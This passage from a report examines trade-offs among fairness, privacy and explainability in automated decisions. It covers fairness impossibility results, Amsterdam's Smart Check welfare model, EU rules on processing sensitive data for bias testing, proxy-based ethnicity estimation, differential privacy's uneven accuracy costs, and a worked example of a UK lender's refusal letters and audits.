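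As the arrest example showed, calibration alone does little to guarantee fair decisions. Sharad Goel makes the same point in a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, and adds that forcing error rates to be equal can harm the groups it is supposed to protect.

### How much can small gaps help?

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) accept the theorem but doubt that practitioners need exact equality. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. If precision and the detection rate are both 70% in each group, the false positive rates are 30% and 20%. If precision is instead 72% in the first group and 68% in the second, and the detection rates are 68% and 72%, the false positive rates become about 26% and 23%. None of the three measures then differs by more than four percentage points between the groups.

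Gaps between groups are harder to keep small when their base rates differ more. With the earlier rates of 50% and 20%, a model that detects 70% to 75% of cases would need a precision of roughly 85% to 90% to keep every gap within five points. A better model therefore makes near-equality easier to reach, as Bell and colleagues also found.

They tested the idea on five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and census questions. For each prediction task and protected characteristic, a program tried to select a set of people for whom false positive rates, false negative rates and precision were all nearly equal across groups. It failed in only 3 of 32 cases. On Taiwanese loan records, where default rates were 20.9% for women and 24.2% for men, it succeeded however many people it had to select. On a German-language exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and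 8.6% for urban ones, it never succeeded.

The program was given everyone's actual outcome before it chose, which is information no lender has. The experiment therefore shows that nearly fair selections exist, but not whether a model could find them from the information available beforehand. It is most useful as an early check, because a developer shouldn't promise small gaps if even a program given the outcomes can't achieve them.

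### Changing what follows from a flag

Green proposes changing the decision as well as the model. He argues that the theorem causes serious harm only when a disadvantaged group is more likely to have the predicted outcome and the institution punishes people for that prediction. Governments can reduce the difference in base rates through better schooling, welfare and housing, and courts can respond to high risk with something less damaging than jail.

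Suppose a court holds flagged people for 30 days longer than others. By Chouldechova's formula, among people who would have had no new arrest, the average difference in detention time between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With rates of 30% and 7.5%, the difference is 30 × 0.225, or 6.75 days. A developer can try to shrink the gap, but this makes something else in the table worse. The court can cut the extra time from 30 days to two, which reduces the average difference to less than half a day without changing the model.

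Green reports that several US jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Support programmes for high-risk defendants have reduced reoffending. When defendants flagged as high-risk receive support, someone flagged by mistake may even benefit, and failing to flag a high-risk defendant becomes the more serious error.

This approach helps least when a decision allocates something scarce. A lender could offer a risky applicant a smaller loan or debt advice, but it can't make refusal harmless. It also has to answer applicants now, while changes to schools and housing take years. Amsterdam had more freedom than a lender. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and objected to Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

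### What an organisation should explain

Since some unfairness will remain by at least one reasonable measure, an organisation should explain which kind it accepted. Ordinary explanations of decisions don't include this. An applicant could learn from Smart Check's interpretable model that their assets or addresses had raised their score, but not that the model wrongly flagged people like them more often than others.

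*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It doesn't say which measure of equality the city used. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still makes this claim and leaves out the pilot results that contradicted it.

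A useful statement would name the criterion the organisation chose and give the results for those it rejected. For the invented tool above, the organisation would state that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but that the tool wrongly flags 30 of every 100 people in group A who will have no new arrest, compared with 7 or 8 in group B. It would also give the base rates and explain how it recorded the outcome, so that readers can judge whether the difference between the groups is real.

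The reasons should explain how each error affects people. Amsterdam had such a reason, because a needless investigation can delay money that someone needs to live on. A tax office that only sends a letter might reasonably give more weight to precision. The organisation should also say which groups it did not test and how the previous process performed. Without the caseworkers' results, nobody could have known that stopping Smart Check would leave a different bias in place.

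Publishing these figures usually carries less risk of gaming than publishing the model's rules, because they are averages and don't show anyone how to alter an application. An applicant can't tell from them whether the flag on their own file is wrong, but the figures do give them a reason to ask for a careful human check, particularly if the organisation knows that its model often makes mistakes about people in their position.

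The best time to publish the choice is before the system starts, while people can still argue for a different one. Amsterdam's city councillors learned about Smart Check in March 2023, the month its pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said that questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified were political, and that the council had not yet settled them.

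## Can bias be measured without collecting sensitive data?

An organisation can find some bias without collecting sensitive data, but it cannot measure how differently its decisions treat two ethnic groups unless somebody knows or guesses who belongs to each group. Tests that change only the name on a loan application don't require this information, but they miss bias that works through proxies such as postcodes. A lender therefore also has to compare its decisions about real people, and privacy law restricts the data it needs for that.

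### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a lender can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The lender can compare ethnic groups only under an exception, such as each applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

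The AI Act originally contained such a law in Article 10(5), but it applied only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. A lender that had bought its credit-scoring model could not rely on this provision, even though the applicants were the lender's.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. Article 4a keeps the permission for developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data and extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's introduction gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, where bias could keep some groups from public services.

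Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same six conditions.

| Condition | What it means for a lender testing for ethnic bias |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | It has to consider tests with invented applicants first |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | It replaces names with codes and keeps the data away from marketing |
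| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality see the data |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | It apparently cannot send the records to an outside auditor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | It may have to collect the data again to check that the bias has not returned |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | It records why other data would not have worked |

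The deletion rule could cause problems. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model, then found bias in the opposite direction when it used the model on real applications. A city in that position would want to keep the data until it had tested the corrected model on real applications, and could argue that it had not corrected the bias until then.

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, when developers will have to look for bias. They can use Article 4a to prepare now, because it is in a chapter of the AI Act that already applies. Article 4a expressly imposes no duty on anyone else to look for bias, so a lender reluctant to check how its bought-in model treats ethnic groups has no new reason to do so.

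Europe's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits in a joint opinion published on 20 January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to the National Law Review, they wanted the processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. A summary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, adds that they wanted it limited to cases where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious. The final text requires strict necessity and a bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it has no separate test of seriousness.

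Disabled people have an interest in both measuring bias and keeping sensitive data private, because disability data is usually health data. In its briefing on the amendments, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) discussed this change first and stressed that biased AI can cause disabled people real harm. A lender can't detect that harm without knowing which applicants are disabled, and many applicants would not want it to know this.

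### Guessing who belongs to which group

US law generally stops lenders from asking about ethnicity except for mortgages, so auditors there often guess it from names and addresses. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and the applicant's district is home to 2% of all group B members and 0.5% of all group A members. Multiplying the figures gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for group B and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for group A, so the chance that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

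Wrong guesses about which group people belong to can make a gap between groups look smaller or larger than it is. In this invented example, 1,000 people from each group apply for a loan. The lender approves 75% of applicants from richer districts and 50% of those from poorer ones. In group A, 800 people live in richer districts, and in group B only 200 do. The table compares the true gap with the results of two guessing methods, both of which assign 80% of each group's members to the correct group.

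| How the auditor assigns people to groups | Approved, A | Approved, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Guesses with random errors | 67% | 58% | 9 points |
| Guesses from the district alone | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

Random errors mix the two groups, which makes the groups look more alike. But when the auditor guesses a person's group from their district, the errors are related to the lender's decisions, because the members of group B whom the auditor wrongly puts in group A live in richer districts and are more likely to get a loan.

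If the auditor knew that the errors were random, the correction would be easy. An error rate of 20% in both groups shrinks the gap to 60% of its true size, so the auditor would divide the 9-point gap by 0.6 to get 15 points. But the same correction would turn the 25-point gap into 42 points. An auditor who knows the error rate but not which people the errors affect can at best report a range. With approval rates of 67% and 58%, the true gap could be anything from 49 points against group B to 31 points in its favour.

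*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines a common kind of audit, which uses a statistical model to adjust for differences such as income before comparing groups. It finds that when ethnicity is guessed, each estimate becomes a weighted mixture of several groups' results, which can hide a real disparity or produce a false sign of discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that a weak proxy can make measured bias too small or too large. It also mentions researchers who look for something closer to the cause of the problem, such as skin type instead of ethnicity in systems that analyse pictures.

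In the EU, guessing people's ethnicity may not avoid Article 9 either. The CJEU held in 2022 that data can be sensitive if it indirectly reveals a protected characteristic, and a file of guessed ethnicities is made to do that. The people in the file also have less control than if the lender had asked them, since they may not know about the guess or be able to correct it.

### Asking people, or letting someone else hold the answers

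A lender can ask applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily. The answers are usually more accurate than guesses, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose the lender in the example sends its survey after the decision. Of the refused applicants in group B, 20% reply, compared with 40% of everyone else. Among those who reply, the lender approved 70% of group A and 71% of group B, so the 15-point gap doesn't appear in the survey data. Asking before the decision, and storing the answers where loan officers can't see them, would prevent the result from affecting who replies. It would not make people who already distrust the lender more likely to reply.

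Small surveys are also imprecise. With 100 replies from each group and no bias in who replied, a measured gap of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

Another option is to have a trusted third party hold the sensitive data. The lender sends its decisions to an organization that already knows people's ethnicity, such as a statistics office, which returns only the approval rate for each group. The lender never learns any applicant's ethnicity, but the office learns who applied for a loan, and it needs its own legal basis for matching the records. The office must also withhold or blur results for very small groups. If only one member of a group applied, the group's approval rate reveals that person's result.

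This seems better than having the lender collect the data and pass it on, which Article 4a appears to rule out. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* also suggests trusted third parties and privacy-protecting data linkage as possible alternatives to unstructured guessing.

Encrypted computation can remove the need for one organization to see all the data. In a simple version, members of group B have the code 1 and members of group A have the code 0. An applicant with the code 1 picks a random number, such as 731, and sends it to the lender, then sends −730 to an auditor. The two numbers add up to 1, but neither the lender nor the auditor can work out the applicant's group from one number alone. (Real systems use much larger numbers.) The lender gives the auditor the reference numbers of the applications it approved, and each adds up the random-looking numbers it received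 for those applications. If the lender's total is 52,310 and the auditor's is −51,760, the two totals add up to 550, so the lender approved 550 members of group B.

The method fails if the lender and the auditor secretly pool their numbers. It also needs applicants to supply their codes, so, like a survey, it is weaker when people decline to answer.

### Why private training costs small groups more

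Privacy protection can create unfairness as well as limit the data available about groups. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training, and using it often reduces a model's accuracy most for small groups.

A neural network learns from small batches of records. For each record, the training program calculates how to change the network's weights to reduce its error on that record. Private training caps the size of each record's change and adds random noise to the total.

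In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested how differential privacy affects a network that reads handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 examples of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the network read 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With differential privacy at an ε of 6.23, it still read 98% of 2s correctly, but only 77% of 8s.

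A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so each one mattered a great deal. The network was also worse at reading 8s, so they required larger changes. Early in ordinary training, the average change was 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for common digits. A cap of 1 reduces a change of size 3 to a third of its original size, but reduces one of size 12 to a twelfth. The added noise can then obscure what remains. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either the cap or the noise alone, and fell sharply only when the researchers combined them. Training for longer used up more of the privacy allowance without closing the gap.

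Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with people. When 500 of 30,000 training photographs showed darker-skinned faces, private training reduced a gender classifier's accuracy more for those faces than for lighter-skinned ones. It also reduced another model's accuracy more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 examples, than on other tweets.

Collecting equal numbers of records from each group would not always solve this. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the unequal harm in a simple kind of network to three sources: imbalance in the data, the cap, and differences in how strongly each group's features indicate the right answer. A group can therefore be harmed more because its records are harder to learn from, even if it is not small.

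Recent tests show that the effect is common but not universal. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) compared private networks (ε = 5) with ordinary ones on six datasets. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Other fairness measures often gave different results for the same dataset. On US census income records, for instance, the accuracy gap grew but the precision gap did not.

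Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate on an ordinary model and reuse them for the private one. Earlier research suggested that choosing them again for the private model could prevent the harm to fairness. When Demelius and colleagues tried this, it narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets and removed the effect of privacy on one, the COMPAS records. Trying many settings on the same people's data also leaks a little information about them.

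Changing the cap can help too. One variant shrinks all the changes in proportion instead of cutting only the largest, which preserves the direction of learning. With well-chosen settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of Demelius and colleagues' six datasets, though it rarely made things worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) keeps the cap from falling below a minimum during training, so that it does not suppress the changes that small groups need. This significantly improved accuracy for the worst-served class.

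Some other remedies use a separate cap for each group or add a fairness requirement to the training. Both require knowing everyone's group, so a lender may need ethnicity data to repair harm done by its own privacy protection.

Private training can still make a model much less accurate for some groups. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested ten versions of six datasets on subjects such as credit, law school and health care. Their neural networks used an ε of 8, a guarantee too weak to rule out almost any membership attack. Private training reliably reduced membership inference, but while some groups kept acceptable accuracy, others, often the under-represented ones, fell to near-random accuracy. They explain this gap with a rough calculation. What a model can learn about a group grows with the square root of the number of records, while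 the noise stays the same. A group with a hundredth of the records therefore has a tenth of the signal.

Stricter privacy limits tend to reduce accuracy more. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, reports that accuracy often fell sharply or training failed when ε was about 1. It also reports that differential privacy can widen gaps between demographic groups unless developers act to prevent it. Few of the studies it covers had checked thoroughly for such gaps.

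### Can a lender guarantee both?

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that a model sometimes cannot satisfy differential privacy and also have exactly equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, even if the developer has complete information about the population rather than a sample.

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Sushant Agarwal found a gap in one of their proofs. The proof needed an example of a model that treated two groups differently, but in its example both groups had detection rates of 100%. Agarwal then used a different argument to prove that the impossibility described at the start of this report holds even if the lender guarantees only approximate fairness.

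Since a model that training can produce from one set of records must also be possible from any other set, Agarwal only had to show that any model that distinguishes between people is unfair on some set. Suppose a model refuses someone from group B and approves someone from group A. A population could consist almost entirely of people with those two records, where nearly all those from group B would repay and nearly all those from group A would default. The model would refuse the good borrowers and approve the bad ones, which is clearly unfair to group B. If it instead refuses the person from group A and approves the person from group B, the same argument shows that it is unfair to group A.

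However, a "possible" outcome can be extremely unlikely. Suppose two datasets differ in 100 records and ε is 1. If a procedure always produces a certain model from the first dataset, differential privacy requires only that it produce that model from the second with a probability of at least *e*^−100, or about 4 in 10^44. Under the theorem, even that probability can violate the fairness guarantee, though it is too small to matter to a lender. Cummings and colleagues avoided the contradiction by designing an efficient method that is private, accurate and approximately fair with high probability.

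The compromise still involves trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2019) found that these can be milder if the model may use group membership when it makes a decision, but the law may treat this use as discrimination. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) showed that giving up some overall accuracy can allow good fairness even under strict privacy.

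### When equal performance exposes people's records

Fairness requirements can also harm privacy by raising the risk of membership inference. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) trained decision trees on law students' records and required nearly equal error rates for white and non-white students with the same outcome. Without this requirement, the model did worst on white students with the unfavourable outcome, who made up 2.7% of the data.

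The fairness requirement raised the model's accuracy on members of this subgroup in the training data from 43.4% to 54.3%, but on new students from the subgroup it rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. The model had mostly memorised individual records instead of learning a pattern. The accuracy of membership inference attacks on the subgroup rose from 71.1% to 81.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. For white students with the favourable outcome, who made up 81.5% of the data, attack accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 51.5%.

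The most exposed students were not from an ethnic minority. For non-white students with the unfavourable outcome, the attack's accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. The risk seems to depend more on whether a subgroup is small and hard to predict than on whether it is disadvantaged in society. These figures are close to a worst case, because Chang and Shokri used knowledge of who was in the training data to choose the attack's cut-offs.

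Simpler models memorise less. With trees half as deep, the same fairness requirement raised the attack's accuracy on the worst-affected subgroup only from 56.1% to 58.3%. Correcting the decisions after training can reduce the risk. In a test on invented data, this lowered the attack's accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 63.9% to 55%, but mainly by making the model worse for others. The model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 47.9% for one subgroup and rose by about two points for the worst-served subgroup.

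Suleymanov and colleagues' 2026 tests support part of this account. Models consistently leaked more about small subgroups, which fits their estimate that one record's influence on the model is inversely proportional to the size of its group. But fairness methods did not always increase the leakage. Their effect depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the method, and a method like Chang and Shokri's sometimes reduced the risk for particular subgroups. A lender therefore has to measure accuracy and leakage separately for each group after any fairness correction, which requires knowing who belongs to each group.

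## How do practitioners weigh these goals against each other?

Practitioners mostly weigh these goals project by project, and they often give lower priority to explaining the decision to the affected person. Regulators ask organisations to justify and record their choices, but rarely say how much of one goal to give up for another.

### Who decides in practice

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used them. Engineers were the most common audience for explanations, which they used to check and repair their own models. These explanations were usually feature attributions. Staff such as loan officers were the next most common audience. Few organisations showed explanations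 to the people affected.

Only three organisations raised privacy as a problem with explanations. More often, the explanations clashed with what experts knew about the subject, took too long to calculate or suggested unrealistic changes. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out the same few very unusual drivers. Publishing those drivers' records would also have exposed the kind of people most at risk from such explanations.

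The interviews describe early practice among organisations already interested in the subject, since most of those using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. Even in this group, one researcher said that explainability, which senior managers promoted strongly, sometimes became a formality. Financial companies had a firmer process, because regulation required their internal risk and legal teams to review each model.

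Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, held 21 interviews with scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They gave each person the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles and asked which three or four mattered most in their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency in 18, privacy in 17, fairness in 10, and people's ability to contest a decision in eight. Many of the participants worked on subjects such as genomics or the environment and made no decisions about individuals, so the lower count for fairness doesn't show that they cared little about it.

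Some practitioners avoided conflicts by refusing to work with sensitive data. Others chose a slightly less accurate model because they could explain it. Clients often settled these conflicts by limiting access to their data or insisting on approving publications. One developer built a system around criteria agreed with a client, but the client then used different criteria to make decisions.

Another participant argued that people need explanations only until they know how often a system works, and a colleague compared this to flying without understanding how planes work. The comparison suits a loan officer deciding whether to rely on a model, but not a refused applicant, who needs to know whether their own file contains a mistake even if the model is reliable on average.

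Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that if an organisation has no policy, whoever builds the system may settle the conflict according to their own knowledge and preferences. The ICO's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* describes a similar gap among UK companies that took part in industry discussions held by the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute in 2019. Participants had no standard way to decide who was accountable for explanations. They were generally confident that they could explain AI decisions technically, and worried more about cost, commercial secrets and people gaming their systems.

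More recent evidence suggests that many organisations still lack a reliable process. In March 2026 the ICO reported on its work with more than 30 employers that used automated decisions in recruitment. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*, describes critical deficiencies in employers' safeguards, risk assessments and openness with candidates. The ICO added in its impact assessment that May that human oversight varied widely and that organisations were unsure how the rules applied to them. The regulator's findings cover only one country, and the employers may not be typical.

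### What official guidance asks for

The ICO (2020) and the Turing Institute give the most detailed advice on explanations. They list six things an organisation can explain: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data it used, how the organisation checked for fairness, how well the system performs, and what effects it may have. Staff, affected people and auditors need different amounts of detail, so an organisation should plan a version for each.

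The ICO says that explanations should not normally require a company to reveal its source code or algorithmic trade secrets. A company can withhold details such as the weight of each input if it records why. The ICO is right about source code, but its claim is too broad for very simple models, which a single exact counterfactual can reveal.

The ICO sees a risk to other people's data mainly when an organisation explains its reasons, its data or its fairness checks, because these explanations can reveal how it treated similar people. It recommends examining this risk in a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of using personal data in a particular way. It accepts more secrecy in fraud detection, but still wants organisations to give as much of the reasoning as they can.

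The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* says that an organisation should identify trade-offs while it designs or buys a system, and look for technical ways to avoid them. It should then set clear criteria, name who is accountable and have someone independent approve the result. The ICO also expects it to record which techniques it rejected and why, and to review the decision regularly. The ICO's *Data protection by design*, a toolkit for audits, adds that someone suitably senior should sign off the decision.

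An organization that buys a system still has these duties. If a supplier's recruitment tool requires a lot of information about each candidate, the employer has to decide whether it can justify collecting that much. If it can't, it should ask for changes or find another supplier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves organisations even more freedom. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists explainability, privacy, security and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and warns that improving one can weaken another. NIST says that measurements can show how large a trade-off is, but that resolving it depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to resolve trade-offs openly and justifiably, but does not set the level of risk they should accept.

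The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft UK guidance from March, is more specific about what a person should receive after a fully automated decision with significant effects. Under the draft, a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found. The lender must also tell them how to comment, contest the decision and get a human review.

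The draft will inform a legally based code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In mid-November 2026, the regulator still said in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, that its guidance on the subject was forthcoming.

### Methods for deciding

Suppose the lender is choosing what to put in its refusal letters. It gives three policies a score from 0 to 10 on each of three goals. (The scores are invented.)

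| Policy | Usefulness to applicants | Past borrowers' privacy | Protection from copying and gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons only | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Main reasons and a rounded counterfactual | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Attribution scores and an exact counterfactual | 9 | 4 | 2 |

**A fixed ranking** puts one goal first and uses the others only to break ties. If the lender ranks privacy or security first, it will give only the main reasons. If it ranks usefulness first, it will disclose everything in the third policy. It will never choose the second policy, a reasonable compromise, because that policy is not the best on any single goal.

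Ranking the goals is quick and predictable, and makes sense where the law already sets the order. But Sanderson and colleagues object that a ranking leaves no room to balance the goals. They also note that organisations may put a goal first because it is cheap to achieve, and compare this to paying lip service to ethics.

**Minimum thresholds** rule out policies that score too low on any one goal, so a very useful explanation cannot make up for a serious leak. If the lender requires at least 5 on every goal, only the second policy passes. However, the first two policies both pass a minimum of 3, which leaves the choice between them open, and a minimum of 7 rules out all three. Fairness limits can fail in the same way. When groups have different base rates, there may be no usable model that keeps every gap small.

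**Weighted scores** allow a gain on one goal to make up for a loss on another. The lender multiplies each score *s* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃, where the weights add up to 1.

Equal weights put two-thirds of the total weight against disclosure, because two of the three goals, privacy and protection from copying, are reasons to withhold information. They give the first policy 7.3, the second 7 and the third 5, so the lender would give only the main reasons. If the lender treated those two goals as halves of one goal, equal weights would give usefulness half the total, and the second policy would win with 7, against 6.5 for the first and 6 for the third.

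The lender has therefore made a value judgement just by deciding which goals to list separately. The scores involve further judgements, which a precise total can hide. The ICO points out that differential privacy can help measure how likely a person is to be identified, but not how sensitive that identification would be. Datta and colleagues argue that adopting any particular formula for fairness, privacy or transparency is itself a choice with consequences.

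Publishing the weights is a partial answer, because it lets people dispute them. The lender can also report how much the result depends on them. If it splits the weight not given to usefulness equally between the other two goals, the first policy scores highest when usefulness has less than 40% of the weight, the second when it has between 40% and 67%, and the third when it has more than 67%. Managers may therefore agree on a policy even if they disagree about the exact weight of usefulness.

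Practitioners can use **a proportionality test** to decide whether sacrificing part of one goal for another is justified. Sanderson and colleagues take six conditions for this test from medical ethics. The favoured goal must have a stronger justification than the one it overrides and a realistic chance of being achieved, and there must be no morally better alternative. The organisation must also override the other goal as little as possible, limit the resulting harm and treat everyone affected impartially.

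The test would rule out refusal letters that give no reasons, because rounding the figures in a counterfactual also protects the model and harms the applicant less. It would also require evidence that copying is a realistic danger. The British tax office lacked comparable evidence when it claimed that openness would encourage fraud.

The test still relies on judgement. One team might favour the option with the greatest total benefit, while another might favour the one that most helps the worst-off applicants. Sanderson and colleagues also warn that the approach may work less well outside medicine, whose practitioners have common goals, a long professional history and stronger accountability.

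In **deliberation**, an organisation asks affected people what they value before it decides. The ICO and the Turing Institute used citizens' juries, in which members of the public discussed several uses of AI. Jurors cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice, where they wanted to challenge decisions and check that they had been treated fairly. In healthcare they cared more about accuracy. An organisation that weighs these goals the same way everywhere would miss this difference.

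People's answers can change as they learn more. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people who better understood statistical parity (equal approval rates) tended to like it less, so a quick survey may measure first impressions. Deliberation takes longer, and the participants may not represent everyone affected. The organisation can also ignore their views, as Amsterdam did when its council of benefit recipients opposed Smart Check.

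The ICO accepts that an organisation may have good reason not to consult people if doing so would compromise commercial secrets or undermine security. But these are often the cases where the organisation most needs an outside view. It could still ask people about the principle, such as whether they would accept a less exact explanation, without showing them the model.

### The refused loan from start to finish

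No single method suits every organisation, as Sanderson and colleagues conclude, and a lender can combine several. Consider again the applicant who earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has two missed payments on file. The model estimates a 27% risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Assume that the lender is in the UK and makes these decisions automatically. (The details and limits below are invented.)

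Before launching the system, the lender tries to avoid a conflict by comparing a complex model with an interpretable one that adds up points for each input. The interpretable model is almost as accurate on new applicants, and no group does clearly worse under it, so the lender chooses it. But anyone with enough exact explanations could copy this model, so the lender has to account for that risk in its letters.

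It then sets minimum standards. Each refused applicant must get reasons specific enough to reveal a mistake in their file, and no letter may describe another customer. Within those limits, it applies the proportionality test and decides to withhold the points and round its counterfactuals.

The lender tells this applicant that their income, missed payments and debt counted against them, in that order. It says the missed payments were in February and October and names the card companies that reported them. It also says it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments in the past year and owed £9,000 or less.

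The exact figure was £9,600. Without the missed payments, the estimated risk would have been 21%, and reducing the debt to £9,600 would have lowered it to 20%. Rounding down to £9,000 keeps the advice correct, but the lender then asks the applicant to pay off £600 more than necessary, and it records the excess.

| Audience | What they receive | What the lender withholds, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | The data used, the main reasons, a rounded counterfactual, and how to get a human review | Exact points, to prevent copying; other people's records, to protect privacy |
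| The employee who reviews the refusal | The whole file, the points for each input and any new evidence | Training records, which the review does not require |
| An independent auditor | The model, test results by group and supervised access to the training data | Names and addresses, which the tests do not require |
| A regulator or court | Any disputed material, for closed review | Nothing relevant to the dispute |
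| The public | How the system works in general, and its error rates by group | The points, to prevent copying; signs of fraud, to prevent evasion |

For fairness, the lender chooses equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. It reasons that the mistake that hurts an applicant most is denying them a loan they could have afforded. In its tests, it approves 84% of the men who would repay and 81% of the women who would, a gap within its limit of four percentage points. It also publishes the default rates among approved men and women, which can differ under equal opportunity.

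To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender gives loans to a small random sample of people who narrowly fail. This costs money and provides little information about people far above the limit. To compare ethnic groups, the lender asks an independent body to match the records and return only the totals.

The lender keeps two kinds of record. The first covers the design of the system, including the policies it rejected, the evidence that copying was a realistic risk, the reason for choosing equal opportunity, any objections and the name of the director who approved it. The second covers each decision. For this applicant, it includes the model version, the data, the points and the letter. A court would need this second record to compare the stated reasons with the real ones.

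The applicant recognises the February payment but not the October one, which belongs to a stranger with a similar name. They ask for a review, and the lender has a month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex. The employee removes the October payment and runs the model again. The risk falls to 24%, which is still high enough for a refusal, and the employee finds no other reason to overrule the model.

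The correction still shortens the applicant's wait. The February payment will be more than a year old by March, so the applicant can expect approval then if they have reduced their debt and nothing else has changed. With the wrong payment on file, they would have had to wait until November. The lender could have kept its whole model secret without affecting this result, but the applicant needed to know the date of the payment and the name of the company that reported it.

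The lender reviews the system every year, and sooner if something suggests that the balance has changed. It reviews early if employees overturn a larger share of refusals, which the ICO says may indicate a problem with the system. It also does so if linked accounts submit a burst of similar applications, the fairness gap exceeds four points, or a new method would allow exact counterfactuals without making copying easier.

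The ICO expects organisations to be ready to halt a system if they cannot find a balance that complies with data protection law. This lender sets itself a stricter rule and will return to manual decisions if two tests in a row exceed the fairness limit. It also runs the same tests on its loan officers, as Amsterdam did on its caseworkers, to find out whether manual decisions would be fairer.
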